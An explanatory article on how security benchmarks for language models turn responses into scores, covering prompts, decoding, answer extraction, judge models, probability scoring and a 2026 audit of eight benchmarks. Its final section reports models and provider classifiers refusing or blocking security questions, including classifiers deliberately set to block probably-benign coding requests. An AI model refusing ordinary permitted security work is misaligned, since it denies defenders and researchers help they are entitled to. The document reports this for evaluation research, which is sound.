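# Constant answers, refusals and invalid outputs in security benchmarks for language models, and their effect on reported accuracy

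## How a model's response to a security question becomes a score

Security benchmarks for language models are sets of questions with known answers. Developers and researchers use them to estimate how much a model knows about computer security and how well it can apply that knowledge, for instance in deciding whether a piece of code contains a flaw. The tester sends each question to the model, looks for an answer in the response, compares it with the answer key, and publishes the accuracy, which is the share of questions the model got right. Accuracy can be low because the model lacks knowledge, as readers tend to assume, but also because it gave the same letter every time, declined to answer, or produced text in which the scoring program found no answer.

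Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SecBench*, a large collection of security questions in Chinese and English, give a typical item. A risk assessment has found high-risk vulnerabilities in a server's file-transfer service, and the organisation shuts the service down. Which type of risk treatment is that: (A) risk reduction, (B) risk avoidance, (C) risk transfer or (D) risk acceptance? The key is B. Suppose five models respond like this:

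| Response | What happened | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | Right letter | 1 |
| "A" | Wrong letter | 0 |
| "I can't help with questions about vulnerable servers." | Refusal | 0 |
| "I am not sure." | No choice, out of uncertainty | 0 |
| (empty) | No text came back | 0 |

Most score sheets give a wrong answer, a refusal and an empty response the same zero, although only the wrong answer is evidence of a gap in knowledge. A model that refused may well know the answer, and an empty response may result from a setting in the tester's software. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page, which displays five models' answers to 5,483 threat-intelligence items, codes each response as either 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records more detail. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the tool has a separate label for a missing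 answer, but the label counts as 0.0 by default, and the default averaging step removes it before the software calculates accuracy. The log can still contain the reason for the zero.

### Five stages between question and score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of security benchmarks from September 2026, describe the path from question to score as five stages, each working on the output of the one before. They write the score of model m as

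score(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

where D is the dataset, P the prompt, I the generation of a response (inference), E extraction and scoring, and A aggregation. The question about the file-transfer service passes through all five.

The dataset holds the question, the four options and the key, B. The prompt combines the question and options with instructions. SecBench's public release includes no prompt, so the auditors had to write one, which asks for only the option letter or letters. Other testers word the request differently. For example, a prompt in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) lets the model reason first and requires a last line with "Answer:" and a letter.

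The model then generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, under settings that the tester controls. These include the decoding rule, which picks each token, a limit on the number of tokens, and any stop sequences, which are strings that end the response when they appear. For SecBench the auditors used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and a limit of 16 tokens, which is enough for a letter but not for a paragraph of reasoning.

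Then an extractor, the rule or program that reads the model's answer out of its response, has to find the B. The audit includes the code of a simple extractor. It searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D. If that fails, it looks for a line that consists of one such letter, then a line that begins with one, and finally any such letter standing alone. The third rule would read a refusal that opens with "Apologies" as the answer A, which would count as correct wherever the key is A. The audit used this extractor for comparisons. In its standardised runs, a language model, GPT-5.4, graded each response.

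Aggregation combines the marks for individual responses into the published score. For the 661 English SecBench questions that the audit covers, the score is a plain average of the marks. Benchmarks with several tasks also need a rule for combining the task scores.

A tester can change the score at any of these stages without changing the model. Berriche and colleagues split the stages after the dataset into nine settings and checked each setting for eight benchmarks, 72 combinations in all. The documentation did not specify the setting in 36 combinations, and it disagreed with the released material in another 8. Two testers who follow the same paper can therefore run different tests.

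### Answer formats

The format of the question determines what the extractor has to find. The most common format is single choice. *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), for example, has sets of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 four-option questions built from standards, books and research papers. Human experts validated every question in the two smallest sets.

Other benchmarks allow several correct options. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) includes 609 questions about logs of malware in action, with up to ten options each. A response gets credit only if it contains all the correct options and no others. If the key is A and D, the answer "D" scores zero, as does an empty response. A milder measure for the same benchmark is the Jaccard score, which *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) defines as the number of options that the response and the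 key share, divided by the number that appear in either. On that measure, "D" scores one half.

True-or-false items allow two answers. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for industrial control systems, includes 466 statements about newly published vulnerabilities, and the model judges each statement against the vulnerability's official record. The vulnerable-or-safe format is also binary, but the model has to judge code. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) uses 834 samples from the Linux kernel, in 417 pairs of the same code before and after a security fix. The models tested could return 1 for vulnerable, 0 for safe, or −1 to abstain.

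Some tasks offer no list of options and require a structured identifier, usually a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. For example, CWE-79 is cross-site scripting. In one CTIBench task, the model must match each of 1,000 descriptions of real vulnerabilities to its CWE number. In another, it must give a severity rating as a coded string of eight components. For that task, the benchmark reports the average error in the resulting severity scores instead of an accuracy.

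Hands-on challenges are the least like an exam. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model uses tools on a target system to try to recover a hidden string, the flag. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) names the NYU CTF Dataset as a benchmark of this kind. A flag is easy to check, but it can be much harder to work out why a run ended without one, since the model may have failed, refused or lost its connection to the target.

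### Reading text or comparing probabilities

A tester can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in two ways. The first is to let the model write and then search the text for a letter, as in the walk-through above. The second is to skip the writing and use the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token. The tester presents the question up to the point where the answer belongs, compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and takes the highest. Widely used test programs support both methods. For example, the *lm_eval.scorers* page of lm-evaluation-harness lists one scorer for generated text and another for likelihoods.

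Comparing the probabilities of the answer options always selects one of them, and NVIDIA's evaluation software stores that option as if it were the model's response. Refusals, abstentions and empty outputs therefore disappear from the results. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", 4% to B and 2% to each of the other letters. If it generated text, this model would most likely refuse, but comparing only the option letters gives it full credit when B is correct. NVIDIA's software also records whether greedy decoding would have produced each option. If it would have produced none of the four, the model would have written something else, so a tester can use this field to recover some of the missing information.

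Scoring a model from its generated text and scoring it from its probabilities can give very different results, and neither method consistently gives the higher score. On RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, Berriche and colleagues measured 45.7% for Google's Gemma-4 from generated text and 86.6% from probabilities. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6, they measured 85.9% from generated text and 59.2% from probabilities. Generated text is closer to what a user would see, which is a fair reason to prefer it for most purposes. It may also be the only option for commercial models. The services through which the auditors accessed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not provide the probabilities they needed.

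### Sorting and counting the responses

When a model answers in free text, each attempt falls into one of five categories. The right-hand column shows the nearest reason code in Inspect, where one exists.

| Category | Definition | Code in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | A response with a readable permitted answer, right or wrong | None needed |
| Refusal | The model declines on safety or policy grounds, or the provider's filter blocks the request | refusal |
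| Abstention | The model declines to choose because it is unsure or finds no option correct | No standard code |
| Invalid output | A response, possibly empty, with no readable permitted answer, which is neither a refusal nor an abstention | invalid_response_format, no_response |
| Evaluator-side failure | A request or grading step fails through the tester's own software or settings, so the tester never obtains or never grades the model's answer | grader_failed, scoring_failed |

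Where the logs distinguish the model's own refusals from the provider's blocks, the tester should count them separately. The code a response receives also depends on what the scorer can detect. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* page explains that the tool's pattern-matching scorer marks any response without the expected pattern as a format error, so it would mark "I am not sure" that way unless the tester adds a rule for it.

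A model gives a constant answer when it chooses the same option for all or nearly all questions, whatever their content. The table has no row for this because each response, such as "B", is valid on its own, and the pattern is visible only across the whole set.

Three counts are enough for the basic figures. Let n be the number of questions attempted, v the number of valid answers and c the number of correct ones. Then:

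- accuracy over all questions = c/n
- accuracy over valid answers = c/v
- coverage = v/n

The first figure is the product of the other two, since c/n = (c/v) × (v/n). Zibaeirad and Vieira define coverage more narrowly, as the share of questions on which the model did not abstain. Their figure matches v/n only when there are no refusals and no invalid outputs.

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 four-option questions with no evaluator-side failures. It gives 150 valid answers, 120 of them correct, and the other 50 attempts are 24 refusals, 10 abstentions and 16 invalid outputs. Its accuracy is 60% over all questions (120/200) and 80% over valid answers (120/150), and its coverage is 75% (150/200). Both accuracy figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them, without the coverage, cannot tell how many questions the model validly answered.

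Either figure should be compared with the chance level, which is the expected score of uniform random guessing. The chance level is 50% with two options and 25% with four, and it drops quickly as the number of possible answers grows. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* includes a task with 263 possible weakness types, where a random guess is right about 0.4% of the time. With ten options and any combination allowed, there are 1,023 possible answers and the chance level is about 0.1%. The models that Deason and colleagues tested on malware analysis questions in this format got between 23% and 34% right, which is far above chance but would look like guessing on a four-option test.

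The chance level also assumes an answer to every question. A model that guesses at random on three quarters of a four-option test and returns nothing on the rest would score 18.75% on average over all questions. A score well below chance is therefore a warning that answers may be missing or unreadable. Tihanyi and colleagues reported that Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini scored between 4.4% and 5% on all four CyberMetric sets. Guessing a letter for every question would have scored about 25%. So would giving the same letter every time, because the correct answers in CyberMetric are spread evenly over the four letters. Missing or unreadable answers are the more likely explanation, and checking the model's coverage would confirm it or rule it out.

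### The September 2026 audit

The most extensive evidence on how much these matters affect security scores comes from Berriche and colleagues, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. They examined eight benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Questions scored |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU computer security | 1 | 100 |
| CyberMetric | 1 | 500 |
| SecBench | 1 | 661 |
| SecEval | 1 | 2,189 |
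| SECURE | 3 | 2,502 |
| CTIBench | 5 | 4,610 |
| AthenaBench | 6 | 8,100 |
| RedSage-Bench | 5 | 30,000 |

The auditors tested ten models in April and May 2026. Two were proprietary (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four were general models with downloadable weights, and four were models that their developers had specialised for security. The auditors first rebuilt each benchmark's original procedure as closely as they could. They then ran the same questions through a common procedure of their own and, where possible, changed one setting at a time to measure its effect on the score. Some changes needed only re-scoring, which applies a different extractor or scoring rule to stored responses and so isolates the effect of that change exactly. Changes to the prompt or the generation settings required re-generation, which means asking the model again. The auditors found 15 recurring kinds of fault.

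GPT-5.4 was both the grader and one of the ten models tested, so its grading could have favored its own responses. To check, the auditors had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-grade the stored responses of nine of the models, including GPT-5.4, on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 0.22 percentage points higher under its own grading. Human annotators also checked 120 responses chosen because they were hard to read, and found that GPT-5.4 had graded 113 correctly. The grading is accurate enough to support the large effects in the audit, but not to separate two models whose scores differ by half a percentage point.

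The audit has gaps that matter for the patterns discussed here. The auditors switched off the providers' content filters for both proprietary models, so their results are little evidence of how often a filter would block a security question in ordinary use. None of the 23 tasks is a hands-on challenge or requires the model to judge whether code is vulnerable or safe. The auditors also did not estimate how much a score varies when the same model repeats the same test. They studied whether scores stay stable when the tester changes details unrelated to the model's ability, not whether the questions measure real security skill. A benchmark could therefore pass every check in the audit while testing little of what a security analyst does at work.

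## Finding out why an answer is missing or unreadable

Phi-3-mini's scores of about 5% on CyberMetric suggest that most of its answers never reached the scorer, but the cause cannot be determined from the scores alone. The model may have returned nothing, the server may have rejected the request, or the extractor may have missed a correct letter. To find out, the tester needs the raw responses. The tester first reads them and sorts them by what they contain, then decides whether each one contains an answer, and finally either re-scores the stored text or asks the model again.

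### From raw responses to a remedy

The tester can start with the responses that the extractor rejected. Several hundred empty strings or copies of one message point to a single cause. Many model services also return the reason each response ended, which separates a natural ending from one forced by the token limit or a content filter. The tester should then read a random sample of the responses that the extractor accepted, because an extractor can find a letter that the model never chose.

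| What the response contains | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A stop sequence that takes effect too early, or a prompt that confuses the model | Re-generate |
| An error message | The service rejected the request | Correct the request and re-generate |
| Text that breaks off | The token limit is too low | Raise the limit and re-generate |
| A copy or continuation of the instructions | The wording of the prompt | Change the prompt and re-generate |
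| A copied list of options | The prompt does not suit the model | Re-score if a choice follows the list, otherwise re-generate |
| An answer with prose around it | The extractor expects a bare letter | Re-score |
| Prose without a choice | The model explained, refused or abstained | Sort into refusal, abstention or invalid output |
| Contradictory answers | The model did not settle on one | Treat as invalid unless the model marks one as final |

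To decide whether a response contains an answer, the tester can ask whether a person who has not seen the answer key could say which option the model chose. The right answer can appear in the text without being the model's choice. Berriche and colleagues give an example from CTIBench's weakness-matching task, where the key was CWE-79. Meta's Llama-3.3 first called the flaw a classic example of CWE-79, then proposed and rejected several other types and never wrote a final answer line. The auditors' grader recorded no answer, which seems right.

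If the text contains an answer, re-scoring is better than re-generating, because it takes little compute and changes only the scoring rule. If the text contains no answer, the tester has to change the prompt or the settings and re-generate. It is best to change one setting at a time and to rerun every model, including those whose answers were already readable, because a change that raises one model's score can lower another's. On the SecEval benchmark, the audit's common procedure raised GPT-5.4 from 0.3% to 82.0% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 78.0% to 71.8%.

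The cause also determines how to classify the response. An empty string is an evaluator-side failure if the tester's stop sequence cut the model off before it could answer. It is an invalid output if the model received the whole prompt, was able to answer and still wrote nothing, even if a badly worded prompt caused this.

### Faults that only new responses can repair

**The prompt.** CyberMetric's released prompt ends with "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stands for the letter of the model's answer. Four of the ten models in the audit did not fill in the letter on most of the 500 questions. Foundation-Sec, a security model from Cisco, returned an empty response to 490 questions, and Primus-Nemotron did so on 401. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, sometimes repeating "ANSWER: X" until it ran out of tokens. Primus-Merged, a security model from Trend Micro, continued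 the text of the instructions on 343.

The benchmark's extractor matches "ANSWER:" followed by a letter from A to D. It rejected all of these responses, and the auditors found no recoverable answer in any of them. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, against a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. When the auditors replaced the placeholder with a clearer instruction, all four models gave valid answers and scored between 85.2% and 95.2% under the common procedure. That procedure also used a different grader and made locally run models write at least 50 tokens, which by itself prevents empty responses. Replacing the placeholder may therefore not account for the whole rise. The placeholder is also a plausible cause of Phi-3-mini's low scores on the same benchmark, though only the raw responses could confirm that.

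**Decoding.** The CyberMetric paper specifies sampling, in which the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, within certain limits. The released program sets no decoding rule and in practice falls back on greedy decoding. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with sampling. Its answers to 274 of the 500 questions changed between right and wrong, and the net gain of 200 means that 237 became right and 37 became wrong.

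The raw responses show that the difference between greedy decoding and sampling has little to do with knowledge. On one question, Primus-Merged with greedy decoding continued the instructions, explaining that X is the letter of the correct answer. With sampling it wrote "ANSWER: A", which was correct. Sampling therefore avoided the placeholder fault on some questions but did not fix it. Gemma-4 and Foundation-Sec scored below 5% under both decoding rules, while Primus-Merged scored 86.0% under the common procedure, which uses greedy decoding and a corrected prompt. For eight of the ten models, the decoding rule changed the score by three points or less.

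RedSage-Bench's released settings include a stop sequence that ends each response at the first line break. This does no harm to a model that begins with its answer letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first and was cut off partway through. The software was left with empty responses, and the model scored 0.0% on all five tasks. The auditors removed the stop sequence, raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 to let the reasoning finish, and deleted the reasoning before looking for an answer. Qwen3.6 then averaged 85.9%, with task scores from 81.4% to 90.1%. Removing only the stop sequence might have recovered less, because the old token limit could still have cut off the longer responses.

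**Token limits.** SecEval allows five tokens per response, which is enough for a few letters. The auditors used GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft Azure service that accepts no limit below 16, so the service rejected all 2,189 requests with an error message. The benchmark's program stored these messages as responses and searched them for letters from A to D. In six or seven cases it found a letter that happened to match the key, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% even though no question had reached it. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. The first stored response would have shown the cause, but a tester who saw only the 0.3% might have suspected refusals, since the questions are about security.

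Even where the service accepts such a limit, five tokens are too few for a model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored 0.4% on SecEval under the original settings and 72.6% under the common procedure. The auditors did not isolate the cause of that rise, but the token limit seems the most likely explanation.

**Prompts that produce the wrong kind of answer.** Some prompt faults lead to answers that are readable but incomplete. SecEval's general instruction asks for "the correct answers", but an individual question's wording may suggest that only one is correct. On the 927 questions with several correct options, the eight models with readable output gave a single letter between 10.1% and 33.0% of the time. These responses scored zero, even if the letter was one of the correct ones. For example, Gemma-4 answered one question with "D: Ensuring backend services" when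 the key was A and D. The auditors attribute such answers to the conflicting wording. The five-token limit may also have contributed, because a model that starts to write out its first option has no room for a second.

In one AthenaBench task, the model must name the attack techniques that a text describes, and the extractor reads only the last line of the response. A model can identify the right techniques in its reasoning but leave them out of that line. The auditors tried three prompts on the same questions: one with no examples, one with four examples, and one that requested step-by-step reasoning. The same model's scores differed between prompts by a median of 7 percentage points and by as much as 40. Because each prompt produced new responses, the comparison cannot show whether higher scores came from better reasoning or from better placement of the answer.

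Re-scoring answers with a better extractor is much less work than asking the models again, but it often cannot repair distorted scores. The auditors compared how much each kind of change reordered the ten models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the prompts and generation settings affected the ranking more than changing the extractor on five of the eight benchmarks. On AthenaBench, the rankings before and after the change had a correlation of only 0.34 for generation, compared with 0.99 for extraction. Extraction mattered more on SECURE, where the correlations were 0.80 for generation and 0.58 for extraction.

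### Answers that the extractor misreads

RedSage-Bench's software applies three scoring rules to each response, and its documentation does not name one of them as the official rule. Exact match requires the whole response to be the correct answer. Prefix match requires only that the response begin with it. The third rule searches the text for a pattern that looks like an answer. The auditors applied all three to the same stored responses (accuracy in percent):

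| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gives the correct letter and then continues in prose. Exact match marks these responses wrong but the other two rules accept them, so this model only needs re-scoring. Re-scoring isn't enough for Gemma-4 and GPT-OSS. Even under the most lenient rule, they score far below the roughly 87% and 85% they reached when the auditors re-generated their responses under the common procedure. GPT-OSS's 25.5% is also close to chance for four options, so the pattern search may have been picking up stray letters from unfinished reasoning.

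A similar problem arises when two extraction rules search different parts of a response. CTIBench's severity task requires the rating string on the last line, but its released extractor takes the last such string anywhere in the response. AthenaBench, which has a nearly identical task, accepts a rating only on the last line. The auditors applied both rules to the same CTIBench responses. The rules gave different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one found a string. The results never differed for GPT-5.4, but they differed in 96.5% of 513 cases for Primus-Merged. In one of these, the model gave the correct string and then added unrelated text about a course unit, so the last line contained no rating.

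Searching the whole response works better there, but it would fail on Llama-3.3's answer about CWE-79, where the last weakness type mentioned may well be one the model had just rejected. The tester has to see how the models write before choosing a rule, and then apply that rule to all of them.

The most misleading case comes from SECURE. One of its questions asks which incident involved adversaries using a rogue master device to control emergency systems. The first two options are (A) the Maroochy water breach and (B) the 2017 Dallas siren incident, which is the correct answer. Primus-Merged began its response by copying the list of options. The extractor took the first option letter it found, the A at the top of that list, and the model scored zero on the question. Primus-Merged gave an explanation or a copied list instead of a plain option on 950 of the task's 1,072 questions, and its score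 on the task was 48 points below that of comparable models. SECURE's developers released no extractor, so the auditors reconstructed the one that failed here, and another tester could have written a better or worse one.

Copied lists lower the score, and if the extractor reads an A from every one, the stored answers also show a strong preference for A that the model does not have. The tester has to rule this out by reading the responses before concluding that a model always picks the same option. Searching from the end of the text solves only part of the problem. In a response that contains only the list, the extractor would read the last option instead of A and create a false preference for that one.

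Extraction failures can also distort a study's wider conclusions. *CyberMaskQA* (Gaddi, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 250 multiple-choice questions about the security of fictional organisations. The instructions asked for only the answer letter and included one worked example. Three models scored between 75.2% and 78.0%, but Ministral-3-8B scored 40.8%. According to the paper, Ministral often wrote a long justification before its letter, and the extraction then failed even when the reasoning was correct. The paper does not give the number of failures, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap they explain.

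The same models also had to find and mask private details in the texts, and Ministral found the largest share, 92.5%. Gaddi and colleagues conclude that models that are better at answering questions are worse at protecting privacy. The study tested only four models, so this conclusion depends heavily on Ministral's low accuracy. If the missing answers were recovered and most were right, much of the trade-off could disappear.

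### Fixed patterns

The simplest extractor is a fixed pattern or a series of patterns tried in order. It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and can be inspected by anyone. It is usually enough for models that follow instructions well. *ABCD* (2026) used four patterns on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options, and for most models the first pattern matched more than 95% of responses.

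Developers have added safeguards against false matches. *SLMJury* (2026) searches for an option letter from the end of the response, so that a final choice overrides letters mentioned earlier. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) looks first for the word "Answer" and takes the last match. Another rule in its extractor accepts a letter only if there is exactly one match in the text, which would stop it from taking an answer from a copied list.

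Extraction patterns are easy to get wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) prints the five patterns its extractor uses. The first matches "answer" followed by a colon or a space and then any letter. Taken literally, it would extract the letter I from "The answer is B", because "is" comes right after "answer", and the extractor would never reach the later pattern written for that phrase. The study also sends each question and response to a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and uses the patterns only when that model returns nothing. But many testers use patterns alone. Trying an extractor on twenty or thirty real responses from each model would expose most mistakes of this kind.

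### A second model as judge

A language model can handle responses that no one anticipated when writing the patterns. In the audit, GPT-5.4 received the question, the key and the tested model's response, and had to extract the answer and mark it correct or incorrect. Its instructions were to look for an explicit final answer, to ignore letters that appear only in the discussion of other options, and not to correct or infer anything.

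The GPT-5.4 judge's verdict differed from that of a fixed pattern on 50,456 multiple-choice responses, about 12% of the total. The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the audit's second grader, matched GPT-5.4's on 98.1% of the disputed responses it graded, compared with 99.6% overall. On the 1,733 responses in which GPT-5.4 found no answer, the two models agreed 94.6% of the time.

Two language models can make the same mistake, so the human checks are stronger evidence. People who reviewed 80 randomly chosen decisions agreed with all of them. The 120 hard-to-read responses comprised 60 in which GPT-5.4 had found no answer and 60 on which it disagreed with the pattern. GPT-5.4 graded 113 of the 120 correctly (94.2%, 95% confidence interval 88.4% to 97.1%). In some of its seven errors, it credited an answer the model had not committed to, and in the others it missed an answer the model had given.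 An error rate of about 6% on hard-to-read responses hardly matters for a model that writes clearly, but it could matter for one whose responses are mostly hard to read.

Other studies are less favourable to judges. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual ways of extracting answers often underestimate models, but that extractors based on language models also make systematic errors. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the researchers began with a judge but went back to fixed patterns for multiple-choice questions, because a human check showed that the judge gave too much credit. Of 345,600 responses, 94.1% matched the existing patterns, which required punctuation or a similar marker next to the letter. After looking at the failures, the researchers added a simple rule for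 responses whose first line is a letter on its own. It recovered another 4.3% of responses, about three quarters of the failures, and left only 1.5% with no readable option.

The design of the judge's task probably affects such errors. A judge that has the answer key while it extracts the answer, as GPT-5.4 did, may read the correct answer into a response that doesn't give it. Extracting the answer first and comparing it with the key afterwards avoids that risk. The judge also needs a way to report that there is nothing to extract. *xFinder* (2024), a model trained specifically for answer extraction, returns the label "No valid answer" in such cases.

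A judge's reply can also be misread. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, examined 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, a widely used testing program. In 27 of them, the judge's prompt quotes a question with lettered options, and the program takes the first A or B in the judge's reply as the verdict. If the judge answers the quoted question instead of grading the response, the program still takes an A or B as the verdict.

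### Letter probabilities

Comparing the probabilities of the option letters removes the need for an extractor, but the most probable letter may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model may be about to write something other than a letter, such as a refusal. Or the most probable token may match a label but be part of an ordinary sentence, like the article "A" in "A firewall would block this". Prefix matching on generated text can produce the same error.

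Guo and colleagues give an extreme example of a model that was about to write something other than a permitted reply. In their prompt, they quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, a small Qwen model gave almost all of its probability to the letter A, because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scoring method rescaled these five probabilities to add up to one, which produced a forecast that looked normal.

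Across three Qwen models, such forecasts could not distinguish readers who answered correctly from those who did not, with an average AUC of 0.49. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance level.) The researchers then began the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next, and the AUC rose to 0.62.

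The check that Guo and colleagues propose is easy to apply to a security test. Before any rescaling, the tester adds up the probabilities of the permitted options' first tokens. If the sum is below one half on a typical question, the model is probably about to write something else, and the tester should look at what it generates without constraints. The scores may still be useful when the sum is low. In another experiment by Guo and colleagues, the rescaled probabilities of "True" and "False" predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, although both words were extremely improbable. A high sum can also be misleading, because "A" may be the article at the start of a sentence rather than an option letter.

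On RedSage-Bench, the scores from repaired generation help to explain why probability scoring raised Gemma-4's result and lowered Qwen3.6's. When the auditors re-generated the responses under the common procedure, Gemma-4 averaged 86.9%, almost the same as its 86.6% from probability scoring, so its low score from the original text was due to unreadable output. Qwen3.6 averaged 87.3%, far above its 59.2% from probability scoring. GPT-OSS had the largest gap, with about 85% from repaired generation and 26.7% from probability scoring. Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS normally reason before they answer, and probability scoring takes the answer letter before any reasoning. This probably explains their gaps, although the auditors did not test it separately.

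Probability scoring therefore suits models that can answer at once, and it can badly underestimate those that need to reason first. It remains common for base models, which have not been trained to answer questions in a set format. When one table combines scores from probabilities with scores from generated text, a difference between two models can come from the scoring method alone. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, scores open models from probabilities and closed models from generated text. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RedSage-Bench, generally scores multiple-choice benchmarks from probabilities but uses prefix or pattern matching on generated text for instruction-tuned models.

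Some testers combine the two approaches and use probabilities only for responses they cannot read. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes an extractor that first tries 12 patterns and then looks for the full wording of an option. It marks the remaining responses as invalid. For these, it keeps the model's reasoning, adds the words "So the correct choice is" and lets the model produce only a valid letter. This gives the model a chance to finish its answer, and because the reasoning comes first, it avoids the main weakness of plain probability scoring. But every response then ends in a letter, even if the model had refused or did not know the answer, so testers should record how many answers they obtained this way. The paper adds that extraction errors were still common after these steps.

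### Whether a format failure should cost marks

Some would argue that a tester should not go to such lengths to recover an answer. A model that writes a page when the prompt asks for one letter has not followed its instructions, and that can matter a lot in practice. A company that feeds a model's severity ratings into another program needs a string that the program can read, so a correct rating buried in 32 lines of text may be useless to it. Other models followed the format when given the same prompt, so the requirement was probably reasonable.

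Berriche and colleagues reply that all eight benchmarks they audited claim to measure security knowledge or skill, not whether a model follows a format. Readers interpret the scores that way too. Giving a correct answer zero because it is in the wrong format makes the score a less accurate measure of that knowledge or skill. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train models after the initial stage, similarly says that evaluation works best when formatting is not a bottleneck, so that the test can measure the model's full capability.

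The measurements are a further reason to keep format out of the accuracy figure. A model's success with a format depends so much on the prompt that readers can infer little about the model in general from its failure rate on one benchmark. Foundation-Sec failed to answer 490 of 500 questions under one wording and gave valid answers under another. Primus-Merged's failures depended on the decoding rule, and GPT-5.4's on a minimum set by the service. A strict format can also reduce the ability the test is supposed to measure. Molfese and colleagues found that format instructions make answers easier to extract, but free text allows better reasoning.

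The objection still holds for models whose output will go into other software. Their ability to follow a format is worth testing with several clearly worded prompts and scoring separately, because one number cannot show both how often a model chooses the right answer and how often it follows the format. On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged began its response with the correct answer 80.0% of the time, which would matter to a security team that reads the answers itself. A developer whose program accepts only a bare letter would need the other figure, 0.3%, which is how often the model gave the correct answer and nothing else.

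## When the model or its provider refuses a security question

Better prompts and extractors can't recover an answer when the model refuses a question or the provider's software blocks it. Security tests are especially prone to refusals because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code could come from either, and a capture-the-flag exercise requires the model to carry out an attack, even if only on a practice system.

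Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and some also run classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect requests and responses and can stop the model from answering. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. When it relaunched the model on July 1 after a suspension, it added a classifier that flags even more harmless coding and debugging requests.

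According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks that trigger a block cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A malware log could therefore trigger a block even if the question about it is harmless.

### Three signs of a refusal

The clearest sign of a block is the stop reason that the provider sends with the response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, the tester receives a response that looks successful but has empty text, the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber". A program that reads only the text would record an invalid output. A classifier can also block an answer partway through, and Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text. If a tester keeps it, the extractor might find an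 option letter in it.

OpenAI uses the error code cyber_policy for models it rates as high-risk in cybersecurity. Its *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if an organisation's traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation's access to these models. Harmless questions then return the same error, so the error no longer shows which question caused the problem.

Provider codes don't cover refusals that the model writes itself. These arrive as ordinary text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes, so the tester has to search for typical phrases. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) combined both methods in a July 2026 comparison of models on offensive and defensive security tasks. Its detector flagged a turn if the provider returned a content-filter code, or if the turn contained a phrase of apology, inability or policy but no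 tool call (a command or search that the model runs).

The researchers describe their phrase search as a heuristic. It would miss a refusal in unusual wording, or one that comes with a trivial command. It could also flag as a refusal "I was unable to recover the flag", which is an ordinary failure, or "I cannot tell which option is correct", which is an abstention.

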